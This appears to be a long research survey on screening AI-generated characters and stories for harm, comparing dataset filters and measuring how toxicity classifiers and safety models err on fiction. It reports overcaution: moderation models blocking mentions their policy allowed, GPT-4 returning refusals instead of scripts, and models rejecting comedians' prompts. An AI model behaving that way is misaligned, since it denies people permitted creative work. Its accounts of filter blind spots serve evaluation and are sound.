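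In 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, and in 2026 it announced closer monitoring of conversations, according to Giella's Newsweek article *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The chats alleged in the Kentucky filing and the characters Graphika counted date from 2025, so they may not reflect the current service.

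Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company cited legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that it had debts of more than $50 million and blamed high development costs. Because the company gave several reasons, the bankruptcy is poor evidence of how harmful its characters were.

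Character.AI is still running. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million and intends to keep it open. The sale includes the AI models and the accounts of adult users, but not those of users under 18. A court must still approve it and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month. The buyer has promised to maintain Character.AI's safety standards. If it changes the model or the filters, researchers will have to test the characters again.

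## How generated characters and stories are screened in practice

A company that prepares characters or stories in advance can screen them at several points. It can vet the list of roles before generating anything, write instructions that steer the model away from bad output, check each profile and each finished story, have people read some or all of the text, and monitor complaints after release. Most public descriptions of these checks come from research papers that introduce a dataset or a method, and these papers often cover screening in only a few sentences.

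### Why a bad profile is cheaper to stop than its stories

If a developer uses a 100-word profile in 50 stories of 1,500 words each, a reviewer reading 250 words a minute needs 24 seconds for the profile and five hours for the stories. A fault is also easier to see in a profile sentence such as "Walter is 78 and leaves every decision to his daughter." In the stories, the daughter might book a doctor's appointment on one page and choose a new sofa on another, and neither scene looks wrong by itself. Rejecting the profile means generating one new profile instead of 50 new stories. If Walter's profile stays in use, the new stories will probably have the same fault.

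Even a mediocre check on character profiles can be worthwhile. If it catches half of the bad profiles, it also prevents about half of the stories that would have inherited their faults. But it can't catch anything the model adds later, and a reviewer who sees only the profile of a cruel prison commander can't tell whether the story will condemn or admire him.

### Vetting the roles and wording the instructions

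The same reasoning applies one step earlier, to the list of roles. *PEACOK* (2023) describes a collection of facts about types of people, such as that a waiter gets tips from customers, for use in chatbots and storytelling systems. The researchers started with about 3,800 personas and ended with 102,097 facts, about 27 per persona. Two paid workers judged each fact, so removing one bad role at the start avoided more than 50 judgements.

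The researchers removed stereotypical and harmful roles by hand, along with roles that were too general, such as "man", or unrealistic, such as "devil". They also excluded culture, politics and religion from the types of fact they collected because they considered these topics controversial.

Their next safeguard was positive prompting. According to the ethics statement, they explicitly asked the model, an early OpenAI system called InstructGPT-3, for optimistic attributes, because earlier research had found that this makes output less toxic. The generation prompts in the appendix contain no such request. They instruct the model to guess a trait, habit, goal, experience or relationship that "can distinguish this person from others". The examples in the prompts are favourable or neutral (an accountant is good at maths, a lion tamer loves animals), which may have steered the model towards positive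 attributes. However, about 40% of the facts came from an older database of common knowledge and a model trained on it, so the prompts did not affect them.

Asking for distinguishing traits works well for personas such as waiters and runners, but it would encourage caricature for a persona such as "an elderly woman" or "a Muslim".

The ethics statement also reports that two workers checked every attribute for toxicity. The printed instructions include a warning about adult content and five questions about each attribute, such as whether it concerns the past, present or future. None of the questions is about toxicity. Workers could mark an attribute as not fitting the persona at all, which may have removed some insults. The researchers may also have given workers other instructions that they did not publish.

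The workers had little time to notice subtle problems. They earned $0.30 for every five attributes and about $18 an hour, which gave them about 12 seconds to answer all five questions about each attribute. When they classified attributes by type, such as habit or goal, the two workers disagreed in 36% of cases. The researchers then used InstructGPT-3 as a third vote.

Stereotypes can also enter through the form a user fills in before the model writes anything. Persona-L is a web-based system that creates personas of people with Down syndrome for designers to chat with. In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), ten caregivers and specialists tried it. The highest age on the menu was 40, because the accounts the team had collected covered people aged 10 to 40. Several participants thought this reinforced an outdated belief that people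 with Down syndrome die young. Some also found job titles such as "waiter" unrealistic for many of the people they knew. A filter on the model's output would not detect the age gap, because the system never generates personas older than 40.

### Quality filters and harm filters

A high rejection rate may look like evidence of strict safety screening when the filter actually measures something else. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, built about 160,000 profiles from the posts of real people on Reddit, Twitter and blogs. A language model summarised each person's posts, and an LLM judge scored the summary from 1 to 10 on five criteria:

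- whether the posts supported its claims
- whether it covered the main facts about the person
- whether it was clear and concise
- whether it left out generic and promotional material
- its overall quality

A profile needed an overall score above 8 and every other score above 7. The judge rejected 26.4% of the Reddit profiles, 26.1% of the blog profiles and 28.2% of the Twitter profiles, or 59,302 in total. None of the five criteria concerns harm, so an accurate summary of a bigot's opinions in fewer than 100 words could get full marks.

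The filter did make the profiles, taken together, answer a personality test more like real people, as the researchers intended. Without it, the average distance from the human answers rose from 0.22 to 0.27.

The check for harm came earlier and applied to the posts. A Llama model labelled each post as high, medium or low quality, and as harmless or not. The researchers kept only harmless posts of high quality, which removed 30% of the Reddit posts, 26% of the blog posts and 60% of the tweets. These figures combine both reasons for removal, so they don't show what share of posts the model considered harmful. The researchers say the harmlessness label covers hate speech, but the examples in their printed prompt are violence, pornography and privacy violations.

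Hu and colleagues acknowledge that removing harmful content can leave adversity and social tension underrepresented. For example, the filter may delete someone's post about being attacked in the street, which would bias the profile toward describing a person with an easier life.

The team looked for stereotypes at a later stage, in which a model rewrites existing profiles to fit a target group, such as people in Germany. Four people compared 210 rewritten profiles with the originals and scored each from 1 to 5 on how well it kept the person's traits without adding unsupported or stereotypical ones. Nine profiles (4.3%) averaged below 4 and were flagged as possible stereotypes. GPT-5.5 scored the same profiles separately and flagged 12. It missed at least one that people had flagged, because it flagged only three of the 70 American profiles and they flagged four.

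This audit is unusually well documented, with printed instructions, a threshold and a sample size. But the reviewers compared one pair of profiles at a time, so they could have missed a bias that shows up only across many profiles, such as a love of punctuality in half of the German ones.

The same team's privacy check was more thorough. GPT-4o searched every profile for full names, street addresses, phone numbers and similar details, and flagged about 1,100 profiles (0.69%). A model replaced the details with invented ones, and five people then checked every rewritten profile. People could review all the flagged profiles because there were few of them and because a phone number is much easier to define than a stereotype.

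### Screening characters who are meant to be immoral

In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) created 211 detailed profiles to find out what makes a character hard for a model to play. Of these, 109 describe characters from well-known films and series, and 102 describe invented people. GPT-4o rated 105 of the characters as immoral, so the researchers had to screen for harm without removing the villains. To deal with violence, harassment and stereotypes in the material, they filtered and "normalised" it with a Claude model, then spot-checked it manually. They warn that some risks may remain.

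Removing every cruel character would have deleted half of the dataset, so the filtering must have relied on a finer distinction, perhaps between a character who despises a minority and a profile that presents the contempt as justified. The ethics statement doesn't specify that distinction or explain "normalisation", which might have included softening the profiles. Such softening would matter in this study because its main finding, like that of Yi and colleagues, is that models play immoral characters less faithfully than moral ones.

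The researchers describe their other checks in more detail. Three graduate students labelled 40 profiles as moral or immoral, and their majority verdict matched GPT-4o's in 90% of cases. A language model also compared the profiles with the source material and found support for 92% of their statements. Like Hu and colleagues, the researchers report much more about the accuracy of the profiles than about their possible harm.

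Jun and colleagues developed a way to make immoral characters more faithful to their profiles, then tested whether it also made the characters' dialogue dangerous. They used a safety classifier, Llama Guard, to assess each line together with the lines before it. For immoral characters, the share of unsafe lines roughly doubled but stayed low, rising from 0.30% to 0.69% in one model and from 0.22% to 0.50% in another. However, they point out that this method can't measure persuasion that builds up over a long conversation.

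### Highlighting sentences for a person to judge

A filter can flag text without removing it. In Persona-L, a detector splits each profile or chat reply into sentences and labels each one as neutral or as a stereotype about gender, a profession or Down syndrome. The system highlights suspected stereotypes and shows a confidence score and an explanation written by GPT-4. It doesn't correct the sentences, because Wu and colleagues wanted the designer to decide. This suits a designer working on a single persona but would be impractical for someone generating 5,000, since a person has to look at every highlighted sentence.

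The detector combines three small language models and was right about 82% of the time. Its score for Down syndrome stereotypes was nearly perfect, but the test had only about 34 such sentences. GPT-4 had also produced most of the Down syndrome examples by expanding 30 sentences, so the test sentences may have closely resembled the training sentences, which would make them easy to recognise.

The participants first looked for stereotypes themselves and then reviewed the detector's flags. They found subtle problems it had missed and harmless sentences it had flagged. Their main complaint was that the persona was always happy. One participant said "everything has an exclamation point". Others said the replies were too long and polished, and that a 12-year-old with Down syndrome would not talk like someone in a job interview. The facts were mostly right, and participants recognised the visual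 schedules and checklists the persona mentioned. The constant cheerfulness is a stereotype because the persona shows no frustration or boredom in the whole conversation. A detector that labels one sentence at a time can't catch this, because a cheerful sentence about liking music is not a stereotype by itself.

### Filters on dialogues and stories

In *Faithful Persona-based Conversational Dataset Generation with Large Language Models*, Jandaghi, Sheng and colleagues (2023) applied two toxicity filters to Synthetic-Persona-Chat, a set of 20,000 dialogues between invented people. During generation, they asked a language model "Is this conversation toxic? Why?" about each candidate dialogue and discarded those it judged toxic. They intended this step to catch bias and hate too, but did not mention either in the question. The same model also rejected dialogues that contradicted the speakers'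 profiles, then chose the best of the rest. Afterwards, the researchers scored the dialogues with Perspective and removed any that scored above 0.8.

In the last round of generation, the second filter removed one of 11,991 dialogues, the only one that scored above its cutoff of 0.8. Another 1,088 (9%) scored between 0.2 and 0.8 and stayed in. In the example of a removed dialogue, a restaurant worker says of the boss, "He's a real jerk," which few readers would consider harmful.

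The first filter may have removed far more, but the researchers give no figure. They attribute the low toxicity to the safeguards built into the language model. For comparison, 29% of the dialogues in Persona-Chat, an older dataset written by people, scored between 0.2 and 0.8, and 53 dialogues scored above 0.8. The generated dialogues are milder than the human ones, which could suit a customer service bot but be a drawback for a novelist.

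Some projects rely entirely on the model provider's safeguards while they generate text. *BiT-MCTS* (Li, Zhang and Wan, 2026) presents a method for writing long Chinese stories that starts with the climax and works outwards in both directions. At each step, a language model scores the plot so far on ten criteria, including consistency, creativity and readability. None of the criteria explicitly covers harm or bias, so a well-constructed plot with a demeaning stereotype could score highly. The researchers ran the method on models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, whose built-in safeguards may differ. A developer who relies on those safeguards may therefore change the safety of the whole process by switching to a cheaper model.

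The researchers reviewed all 60 stories in the evaluation by hand before showing them to the eight annotators who would judge their literary quality, and found none with overtly harmful content. The new method produced 20 of the stories, and two competing methods produced 20 each. Together, the stories contained about 360,000 tokens, based on the average lengths in the paper.

Reading stories this carefully doesn't scale well beyond 60. With a different model, the new method's stories averaged almost 59,000 tokens each, so 60 of them would have been about ten times as much text to read. The standard was also low, since a story with no overtly harmful content can still give every woman in it the same fate. It was reasonable for the researchers' aim of protecting the annotators from offensive material.

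Filters of this kind can also screen stories written by people. For *STORYWARS*, Du and Chilton (2023) collected about 76,000 stories from a website where users took turns writing chapters. They used OpenAI's moderation service and Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, to remove stories containing toxic or sexual content, threats, insults, hatred of identity groups or self-harm. They also removed stories that were very short, unpopular, garbled or not in English. The final dataset has 40,135 stories, just over half the original number, but the paper's description of the cleaning doesn't give a separate count of stories removed for harmful content.

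Using two classifiers makes sense if each catches content the other misses, but it also adds their false positives together. The list of unwanted content is a poor fit for fiction. The researchers intended the dataset for training models to write stories, and a model trained only on stories without insults or threats may have even more trouble writing convincing villains.

### Private stories and user-made characters

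A false positive on a public service can compromise a user's privacy, whereas in a research project it only removes a line of text. In Latitude's text adventure game AI Dungeon, players type what their character does and a language model continues the story. In 2021, the game ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. Tom Simonite reported in Wired (*It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker*, 2021) that some players were using it to generate sexual scenes involving children. OpenAI told Latitude to act, and in April Latitude introduced an automated system to flag such content, with staff to review the flagged stories.

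Players soon complained that harmless phrases such as "8-year-old laptop" triggered the system, probably because it reacted to a child's age without checking what the age referred to. Others objected that staff could now read private stories, including sexual ones that involved only adults. A player could rephrase a wrongly blocked sentence, but because a flag could also lead to human review, the same mistake could expose a private story to a stranger.

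In August 2021, Latitude stopped moderating private stories by hand. Under its replacement policy, automated limits restrict what the model generates in private play, and published stories must follow content rules. The content rules protect readers, and a moderator can read a published story without invading anyone's privacy. In a private story, the company is mainly responsible for what its own model writes, and it can restrict that without having anyone read the result. However, without human review, the company learns less about what its filter misses.

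Services that host user-made characters have less control over the early stages, because users choose the roles and write the profiles. Chai, which runs an app for such characters, published its approach in *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023). Its three parts are content safeguarding, stability and robustness, and operational transparency and traceability. Traceability is especially useful after release. If a user complains about an abusive reply, the company needs to know which version of the character and which model produced it to decide whether to edit the profile, change the model or adjust the filter. The framework is a company's account of its own product, so it is better evidence of what Chai intended than of how well its safeguards work.

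### What the descriptions leave out

The table compares what the research papers specify where they describe their checks for harm.

| Project | Check for harm | Criterion or threshold | Number removed or flagged | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PEACOK* | Roles filtered by hand, positive prompts, paid workers | No printed question on toxicity | Not given | Two workers per attribute |
| Synthetic-Persona-Chat, Jandaghi and colleagues | Language model, then Perspective | Perspective score above 0.8 | Language model: not given; Perspective: one in the last round | None described |
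| 211 profiles, Jun and colleagues | Claude model, then people | Not given | Not given | Spot checks, number not given |
| BiT-MCTS, Li and colleagues | People | "Overtly harmful" | None | All 60 stories in the human evaluation |
| Persona-L, Wu and colleagues | Detector that highlights sentences | Label with a confidence score | Removes nothing | The user decides |
| STORYWARS, Du and Chilton | Two classifiers | Categories listed, no thresholds | Not given separately | None described |
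| Profiles from real posts, Hu and colleagues | Language model labels posts; audit of rewritten profiles | Prompt for posts; score below 4 in the audit | Posts: not given separately; audit: 9 of 210 | Four people read 210 rewritten profiles |

The missing thresholds make the work hard to repeat. Detoxify gives scores between 0 and 1, and removing everything above 0.5 produces a different collection from removing everything above 0.9. Another team could run the same classifiers on the same 76,000 stories and end up with thousands more or fewer.

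A reader can't tell whether a filter did anything without knowing how many items it removed. "We filtered harmful content" could describe a filter that removed one dialogue or one that removed a third of the collection. A count for each reason for removal would also show when a project has presented a quality filter as a safety measure.

Sample size matters most for spot checks, and the phrase "manual spot checks" doesn't specify it. If reviewers found nothing wrong in 10 of the 211 profiles, dozens of bad ones could easily remain. That would be much less likely if they had checked 150.

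What reviewers look for depends on their instructions. Suppose a story has a kind, helpless grandmother whose grandson does all her banking. A reviewer told to look for overtly harmful content will pass it, but one using the instructions that Hu and colleagues printed, which mention reducing a person to a group stereotype, might stop to consider it. If a paper reports only that people read the stories, its readers can't tell which kind of review took place.

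None of the descriptions in the table breaks down the removed items by the group they portrayed. A filter that deletes 2% of the stories about white characters and 8% of those about Black characters makes the collection less representative, even if each deletion seems defensible. A team that kept its deleted stories could easily check for this.

These gaps are understandable, since screening is a side issue in most of the papers and space is limited, but a useful description can be short. A team might write that its filter flagged 140 of 5,000 profiles at a threshold of 0.5, and that two people read all 140 and removed 60. It might add that they also read a random 200 of the remaining 4,860 and found three more to remove, and put the reviewers' instructions in an appendix. Readers could then work out that the filter had probably missed about 70 bad profiles.

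## Tests of automated filters on personas and fiction

Researchers test how often a filter is right by running it on texts that people have already labelled as harmful or harmless, because the number of texts it removes shows only how strict it is. Few of these tests use generated characters or stories, so much of the evidence comes from social media posts, web pages and chat logs.

### How the four kinds of filter decide

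A word list flags any text that contains a listed word, whatever the context. A list that includes "kill" therefore blocks a sentence about killing cancer cells, an example from *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026). A word list also misses every word that isn't on it. In the tests in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a word list flagged nothing in romanised Hindi (Hindi written in Latin letters), so it raised no false alarms but missed all of the implicit hate.

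A trained toxicity classifier learns from many texts that people have rated. It gives a new text a high score if the text resembles those the raters called toxic. Its standard comes from the raters' habits, since it has no written rule to apply.

A safety model is a language model trained to judge whether text is safe. Some safety models sort texts into fixed categories. Others, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard, apply a policy that the developer supplies and can change without retraining the model. An LLM judge works similarly but is a general-purpose model without this training.

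With either kind of model, the result depends a lot on how the policy is worded. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) uses two contrasting policies on hate speech. The permissive one removes a post only if it explicitly dehumanises people because of a characteristic such as race or religion. The strict one removes anything derogatory or disrespectful towards anyone, whatever the intent, and ends "When in doubt, remove." Only the strict policy would remove the innkeeper's line calling a guest a fool. Both would probably remove the prison commander's line calling his prisoners vermin, because neither makes an exception for fiction.

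### Recall, precision and false positives

*TWGuard* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a safety model from Meta, on Taiwanese text. The paper reports the numbers of errors and their percentages, from which the other counts follow:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 75 | 58 | 133 |
| Harmless | 14 | about 525 | about 540 |

The filter flagged 75 of the 133 harmful texts (56% recall), and 75 of its 89 flags were correct (84% precision). The other 14 flags were on harmless texts, about 2.6% of all harmless texts (the false positive rate). Many of the 58 harmful texts it missed contained local slang or expressed hostility indirectly.

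Precision depends heavily on how common harmful texts are. About a fifth of this test set was harmful. If a developer ran the same filter on 5,000 profiles that included only 50 harmful ones, with the same recall and false positive rate, it would catch 28 of the 50 and also flag about 129 harmless profiles. Precision would fall to 18%.

A filter can also have high precision and still miss most of the harm. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found that 84% of the posts the social network Bluesky's moderation service labelled were harmful, but that the service caught only 22% of the harmful posts in a random sample. Its precision was 51% for posts it labelled "rude", a category on which people often disagree.

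### Perspective and its closure

Much of the research on toxic personas depends on Perspective, the trained classifier that Deshpande and colleagues used in their ChatGPT experiment. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers about it or based on it. Researchers tested Perspective itself in 83 of these papers, used it to evaluate language models in 61, to study online discussion in 50, and to filter training data in 29. The remaining 18 were critiques.

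Some of the reported faults begin with the training labels. Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive someone away, but raters were instructed to accept either one alone, so the classifier learned a broader definition than the published one.

Perspective ignored the speaker and the conversation, and it scored only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit. That is roughly 85 words, so even a 100-word character profile would be cut off. A 1,500-word story would be scored on its opening paragraph alone, however abusive the rest was. If Jandaghi and colleagues submitted their generated dialogues whole, this limit may help explain why Perspective removed only one of almost 12,000. Splitting a long text into pieces avoids the problem but gives the filter more chances to raise a false alarm.

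The scores are also uncalibrated. With a calibrated classifier, 70% of the texts that score 0.7 would be toxic. Jigsaw adjusted Perspective's scores to a set of texts in which half were toxic, and no ordinary collection looks like that. Suppose that a score of 0.7 were exactly right for such a set. In a collection where only 2% of texts are toxic, the odds that a text with this score is toxic would be

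(0.7 ÷ 0.3) × (0.02 ÷ 0.98) ≈ 0.048

which is a probability of about 4.5%. A score can still rank texts from milder to ruder, but "above 0.7" has no fixed meaning.

Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without giving version numbers or listing the changes. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts in 2023, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, and a published ranking of 37 language models changed. The prompts that Deshpande and colleagues took from this collection might no longer be balanced by toxicity under a later version of Perspective.

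Scores from different languages are also hard to compare. In *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2024), German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines had a median Perspective score of 0.132, while their English translations had a median of 0.012. Machine translation can soften a text, but that is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap, because translating Italian tweets hardly changed their scores. On average, a moderator who relied on Perspective would remove four times as many tweets in German as in English translation. A German-speaking character could therefore look much ruder than an English-speaking one with the same lines.

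Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind and offers no direct help with switching to another.

After that date, nobody can score a new model's output with the classifier used in 2023. If a new model given the persona "a bad person" scores 0.30 on a different classifier, that score can't be compared with ChatGPT's 0.62, because both the model and the measure have changed. Comparisons within a single study are safer, such as between "a bad person" and no persona, because one tool scored both. Only researchers who kept their generated texts, and not just the scores, can score old and new output with the same replacement classifier.

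Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. A researcher could run a new classifier on those texts to see how its scores relate to Perspective's, though the relation may differ between villains' speeches and online comments.

The replacements also have faults. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and, according to its documentation, treats profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. OpenAI can change the model behind its free moderation service without changing the model's name. Safety models with public weights stay fixed, but the prompts that define harm for them can differ between studies.

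### Implicit hate

Implicit hate expresses contempt for a group without slurs or swearing. The best-known collection, ToxiGen, published by Hartvigsen and colleagues in 2022, has 274,000 machine-generated statements about 13 minority groups. In an example quoted by Surana and colleagues, the members of a group are described as poor "because they don't value education". Hartvigsen and colleagues found that standard toxicity classifiers did worse on such statements than on openly hateful ones.

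Surana and colleagues used ToxiGen to test DExperts, a method that makes a model's output less toxic while the model is generating it. DExperts combines a base model with an "expert" trained on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones:

P ∝ P_base × (P_expert ÷ P_anti)^α

With α = 1.5, the value used in the study, DExperts cuts a word's weight to an eighth if the anti-expert gives it four times the probability that the expert does. When applied to GPT-2, a small model from 2019, DExperts kept every continuation of ordinary web text below a toxicity score of 0.5. With prompts from ToxiGen, 98.5% of continuations scored below 0.5.

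This 1.5-point drop is weak evidence of how much implicit hate remained. Perspective scored the continuations, and a hateful one could still score 0.1. The expert and anti-expert were also trained on Jigsaw's comments, so the method and its measure probably miss similar kinds of toxicity. The ToxiGen continuations were also longer, at up to 30 tokens instead of 20, which left more room for toxic text.

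*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* tests filters on implicit hate. A small version of Qwen3Guard, a safety model from Alibaba, missed 15% of it in English, between 19% and 50% in most other languages and 72% in romanised Hindi. PolyGuard, another safety model, missed less than 6% in every language except Arabic and romanised Hindi, but it also flagged 57% to 69% of the harmless texts written to contrast with the hateful ones. Each language had only about 20 sentence patterns for implicit hate, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

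### Twenty LLM judges on companion chats

*AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested 20 LLM judges on 2,123 Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit as screenshots. Each model assigned every conversation to one of nine categories, such as verbal aggression, manipulation or no harm.

GPT-4o agreed with the human label about 86% of the time, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each agreed 83% of the time, and Llama 3 8B agreed only 26% of the time. About 48% of the conversations were in the sexual category, so choosing that category every time would have matched the human label more often than Llama 3 8B did.

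The judges were better at some explicit content than at subtle harm. Only one of the 20 had a precision below 80% for sexual behaviour, and only two for substance abuse. For manipulation, the highest precision was 75%. Manipulation is also rare in the collection, and a few wrong labels reduce precision more in a rare category. The difference between explicit and subtle harm doesn't explain all the results, because 17 judges were below 80% for self-harm and suicide, which people often discuss openly.

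Fiction caused some of the false positives. In one role-played scene, a man drags the user away while members of a group attack one another over the loss of their "sacrifice". The human label was "no harm", but some automated judges labelled the scene as physical aggression. Of the 465 harmless conversations, Mistral Medium 3 flagged 417 (90%), GPT-5.4 flagged 26% and a small Qwen model flagged 3%.

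These rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary chats, because the researchers kept only conversations that at least four of six language models flagged as unsafe. The harmless ones were therefore unusually easy to mistake for harmful ones. But the published rates don't fully fit this selection method. If every harmless conversation drew at least four flags, the six models' false positive rates should add up to at least 4, but they add up to about 2.7.

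The labels also depend partly on the judges. One person labelled the conversations, then revised the labels while able to see the judges' most common answers. This favours judges that usually agree with the majority.

### Models that read a written policy

In mid-2026, the strongest policy-reading models still made frequent mistakes when a policy had many rules. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, gave models 1,000 conversations from ten fields, including discrimination and defamation. The models had to list every rule that a conversation broke. In the easiest version, a policy had about 16 independent rules. A harder version added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest expressed the rules in invented terms that no model could know from training. The table gives the percentage of completely correct lists:

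| Model | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | In invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

A list is completely correct only if the model is right about all 16 rules. If errors on different rules were independent, GPT-5.5's 54% would correspond to about 96% accuracy on each rule (0.96¹⁶ ≈ 0.52). A developer who wants only a yes or no on a single rule can therefore expect far fewer errors than the table shows. The last two rows also support checking one rule at a time, although a 16-rule policy then needs 16 checks for every text.

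For fiction, the type of error a filter makes matters as much as the number of errors. Zhang and colleagues found that models often matched keywords without checking who held the view. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement as the chatbot's own when the chatbot had attributed it to someone else or denied it. A novel consists largely of statements that the author attributes to characters. The test contained no novels, but a model with this fault would probably mistake a villain's opinion for the author's.

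Models may also apply general caution when given a narrower policy. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026), some models blocked requests that only mentioned a harmful procedure, even though the criterion they were given allowed such mentions.

### Television scripts

In *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024) provide the clearest evidence of over-flagging in fiction. They collected up to three synopses for each of 1,392 first-season episodes of 100 popular American television shows. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote scripts from the synopses, and OpenAI's moderation service checked these scripts and 81 real ones from the same shows.

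The service flagged 18.6% of the GPT-3.5 scripts, 17.2% of the GPT-4 scripts and 69.1% of the real ones. It flagged half of the real scripts from episodes rated TV-PG, a rating that only warns parents of younger children.

Length could account for much of the gap between real and generated scripts. The real scripts averaged about 11,700 words, roughly 20 times as many as the generated ones. If every stretch as long as a generated script had an independent 18.6% chance of a flag, the share of real scripts with at least one flag would be

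1 − 0.814²⁰ ≈ 0.98

This is only a rough guide, because the service scored each script as a whole, but it shows that the real scripts were not necessarily more violent or offensive line for line. GPT-4 also seems to have toned down some stories. Detailed synopses were flagged more often than the scripts it wrote from them, and some of its "scripts" were refusals.

Violence was by far the most common reason for a flag, and the superhero series *Luke Cage* and *Daredevil* had the largest shares of flagged scripts. Many of these flags were accurate, since the scenes did contain violence. They are false positives only by the standard of a broadcaster or novelist, who doesn't want to remove every fight. A developer using a ready-made service therefore needs to check the reason for each flag, and could ignore "violence" while acting on "hate".

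Scores for hate were very low in both real and generated scripts. Either hateful speech is rare in popular television, or the service was bad at recognising it. The audit used a 2023 version of the service, so its exact rates are out of date.

### Dialects and mentions of minority groups

Filters also make more mistakes with text about some groups than others. In Jigsaw's early tests of its Perspective filter, the harmless sentence "I am a gay man" got a high toxicity score. According to *Lost in Moderation* (2025), commercial moderation services over-flagged texts about Black, Muslim, Jewish and LGBTQIA+ people, partly because the group names themselves triggered flags. The services also flagged replies that opposed hate speech.

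In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) found similar differences in newer safety models. They used sentences from web pages that at least one of four older filters had flagged. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 22% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The figures were 30% for women and 19% for men.

These differences don't prove that the models react to the identity itself, because the groups may appear in different kinds of text. Llama Guard flagged 96% of the sentences about Central Americans, compared with 26% for other regions. But a list of sexual words matched 99% of the same sentences, so many of them may have come from pornography or adverts for sex work. Two students who read a sample of 500 sentences would have kept 91% of what the safety models flagged. The researchers had filled that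 sample with sentences on which the filters disagreed, so the figure is not an ordinary error rate.

Changing only the name of the group gives a fairer test. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When to Invoke*, do this with sentences such as "[group] should not be allowed to live here." In their illustration, a model scores the sentence 0.88 for Black people, 0.69 for white people and 0.82 for immigrants. Their method, FairToT, asks the model to judge again if a risk score R reaches 0.35:

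R = 0.5 × min(V, 0.25) ÷ 0.25 + 0.5 × E

V is the variance of the scores across groups for one sentence, and E measures how much the model's treatment of each group varies from sentence to sentence. In the illustration, V is only about 0.006, which adds 0.013 to R. The method would correct this example, by the printed formula, only if E were above 0.67, an extreme value.

FairToT reduced the differences between groups on three collections of implicit hate. However, its second prompt instructs the model to keep the scores within 0.02 of each other, so more equal scores were expected. A model can follow that instruction and give every group the same wrong score. Swapping the group is still a useful check on any filter, because a developer can take 100 profiles, change only the group and count how many decisions change.

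Dialect is harder to swap because it affects everything a character says. Hartmann and colleagues cite several studies in which Perspective or similar classifiers disproportionately flagged African American English. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) describes a similar problem with slurs that transgender and nonbinary people have reclaimed and use among themselves. A filter may therefore delete a friendly conversation between two transgender characters who use these words, but keep a polite one in which a neighbour says that transgender people can't be trusted with children.

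In *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), comedians who tried language models as writing aids reported that the models rejected prompts for material from the perspective of someone who shared the comedians' identity. In Penn Engineering's *Censoring Creativity* (2024), Danaë Metaxa, one of the researchers on the television audit, notes the irony that excessive filtering silences the same groups that are most exposed to hate speech from an unfiltered model.

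### Moving the threshold

Lowering a filter's threshold catches more harmful texts (higher recall) but also flags more harmless ones. Raising it has the opposite effect. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), no threshold gave both high recall and high precision for hate speech on Twitter in any language. Much of the difficulty came from swearing and aggression that targeted no protected group, which the classifiers mistook for hate speech. In fiction, a rude innkeeper's dialogue would cause the same confusion.

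LLM judges that answer only yes or no have no visible threshold, but changing the prompt can change how much they flag, much as moving a threshold would. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that Gemma 3 flagged 28% of random posts with one kind of example in its instructions and 55% with another. Human reviewers flagged 2.4%. Gemini 3.5 stayed below 6% whatever the examples, so the choice of model can matter more than the wording.

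The trade is only worthwhile if harmful texts tend to score higher than harmless ones. In romanised Hindi, the larger Qwen3Guard caught 23% of the implicit hate and flagged 20% of the harmless texts, while PolyGuard caught 60% and flagged 57%. Both models flagged hateful texts hardly more often than harmless ones, even though PolyGuard caught far more of the hate.

A toxicity classifier cannot reliably distinguish polite stereotypes from other courteous text, because both score about equally low. Suppose that 500 of 5,000 profiles contain such a stereotype and that their scores are spread just like those of the other 4,500. A threshold low enough to catch 250 of them would also flag about 2,250 harmless profiles. About one in ten flagged profiles would contain a stereotype, the same share as in a random sample.

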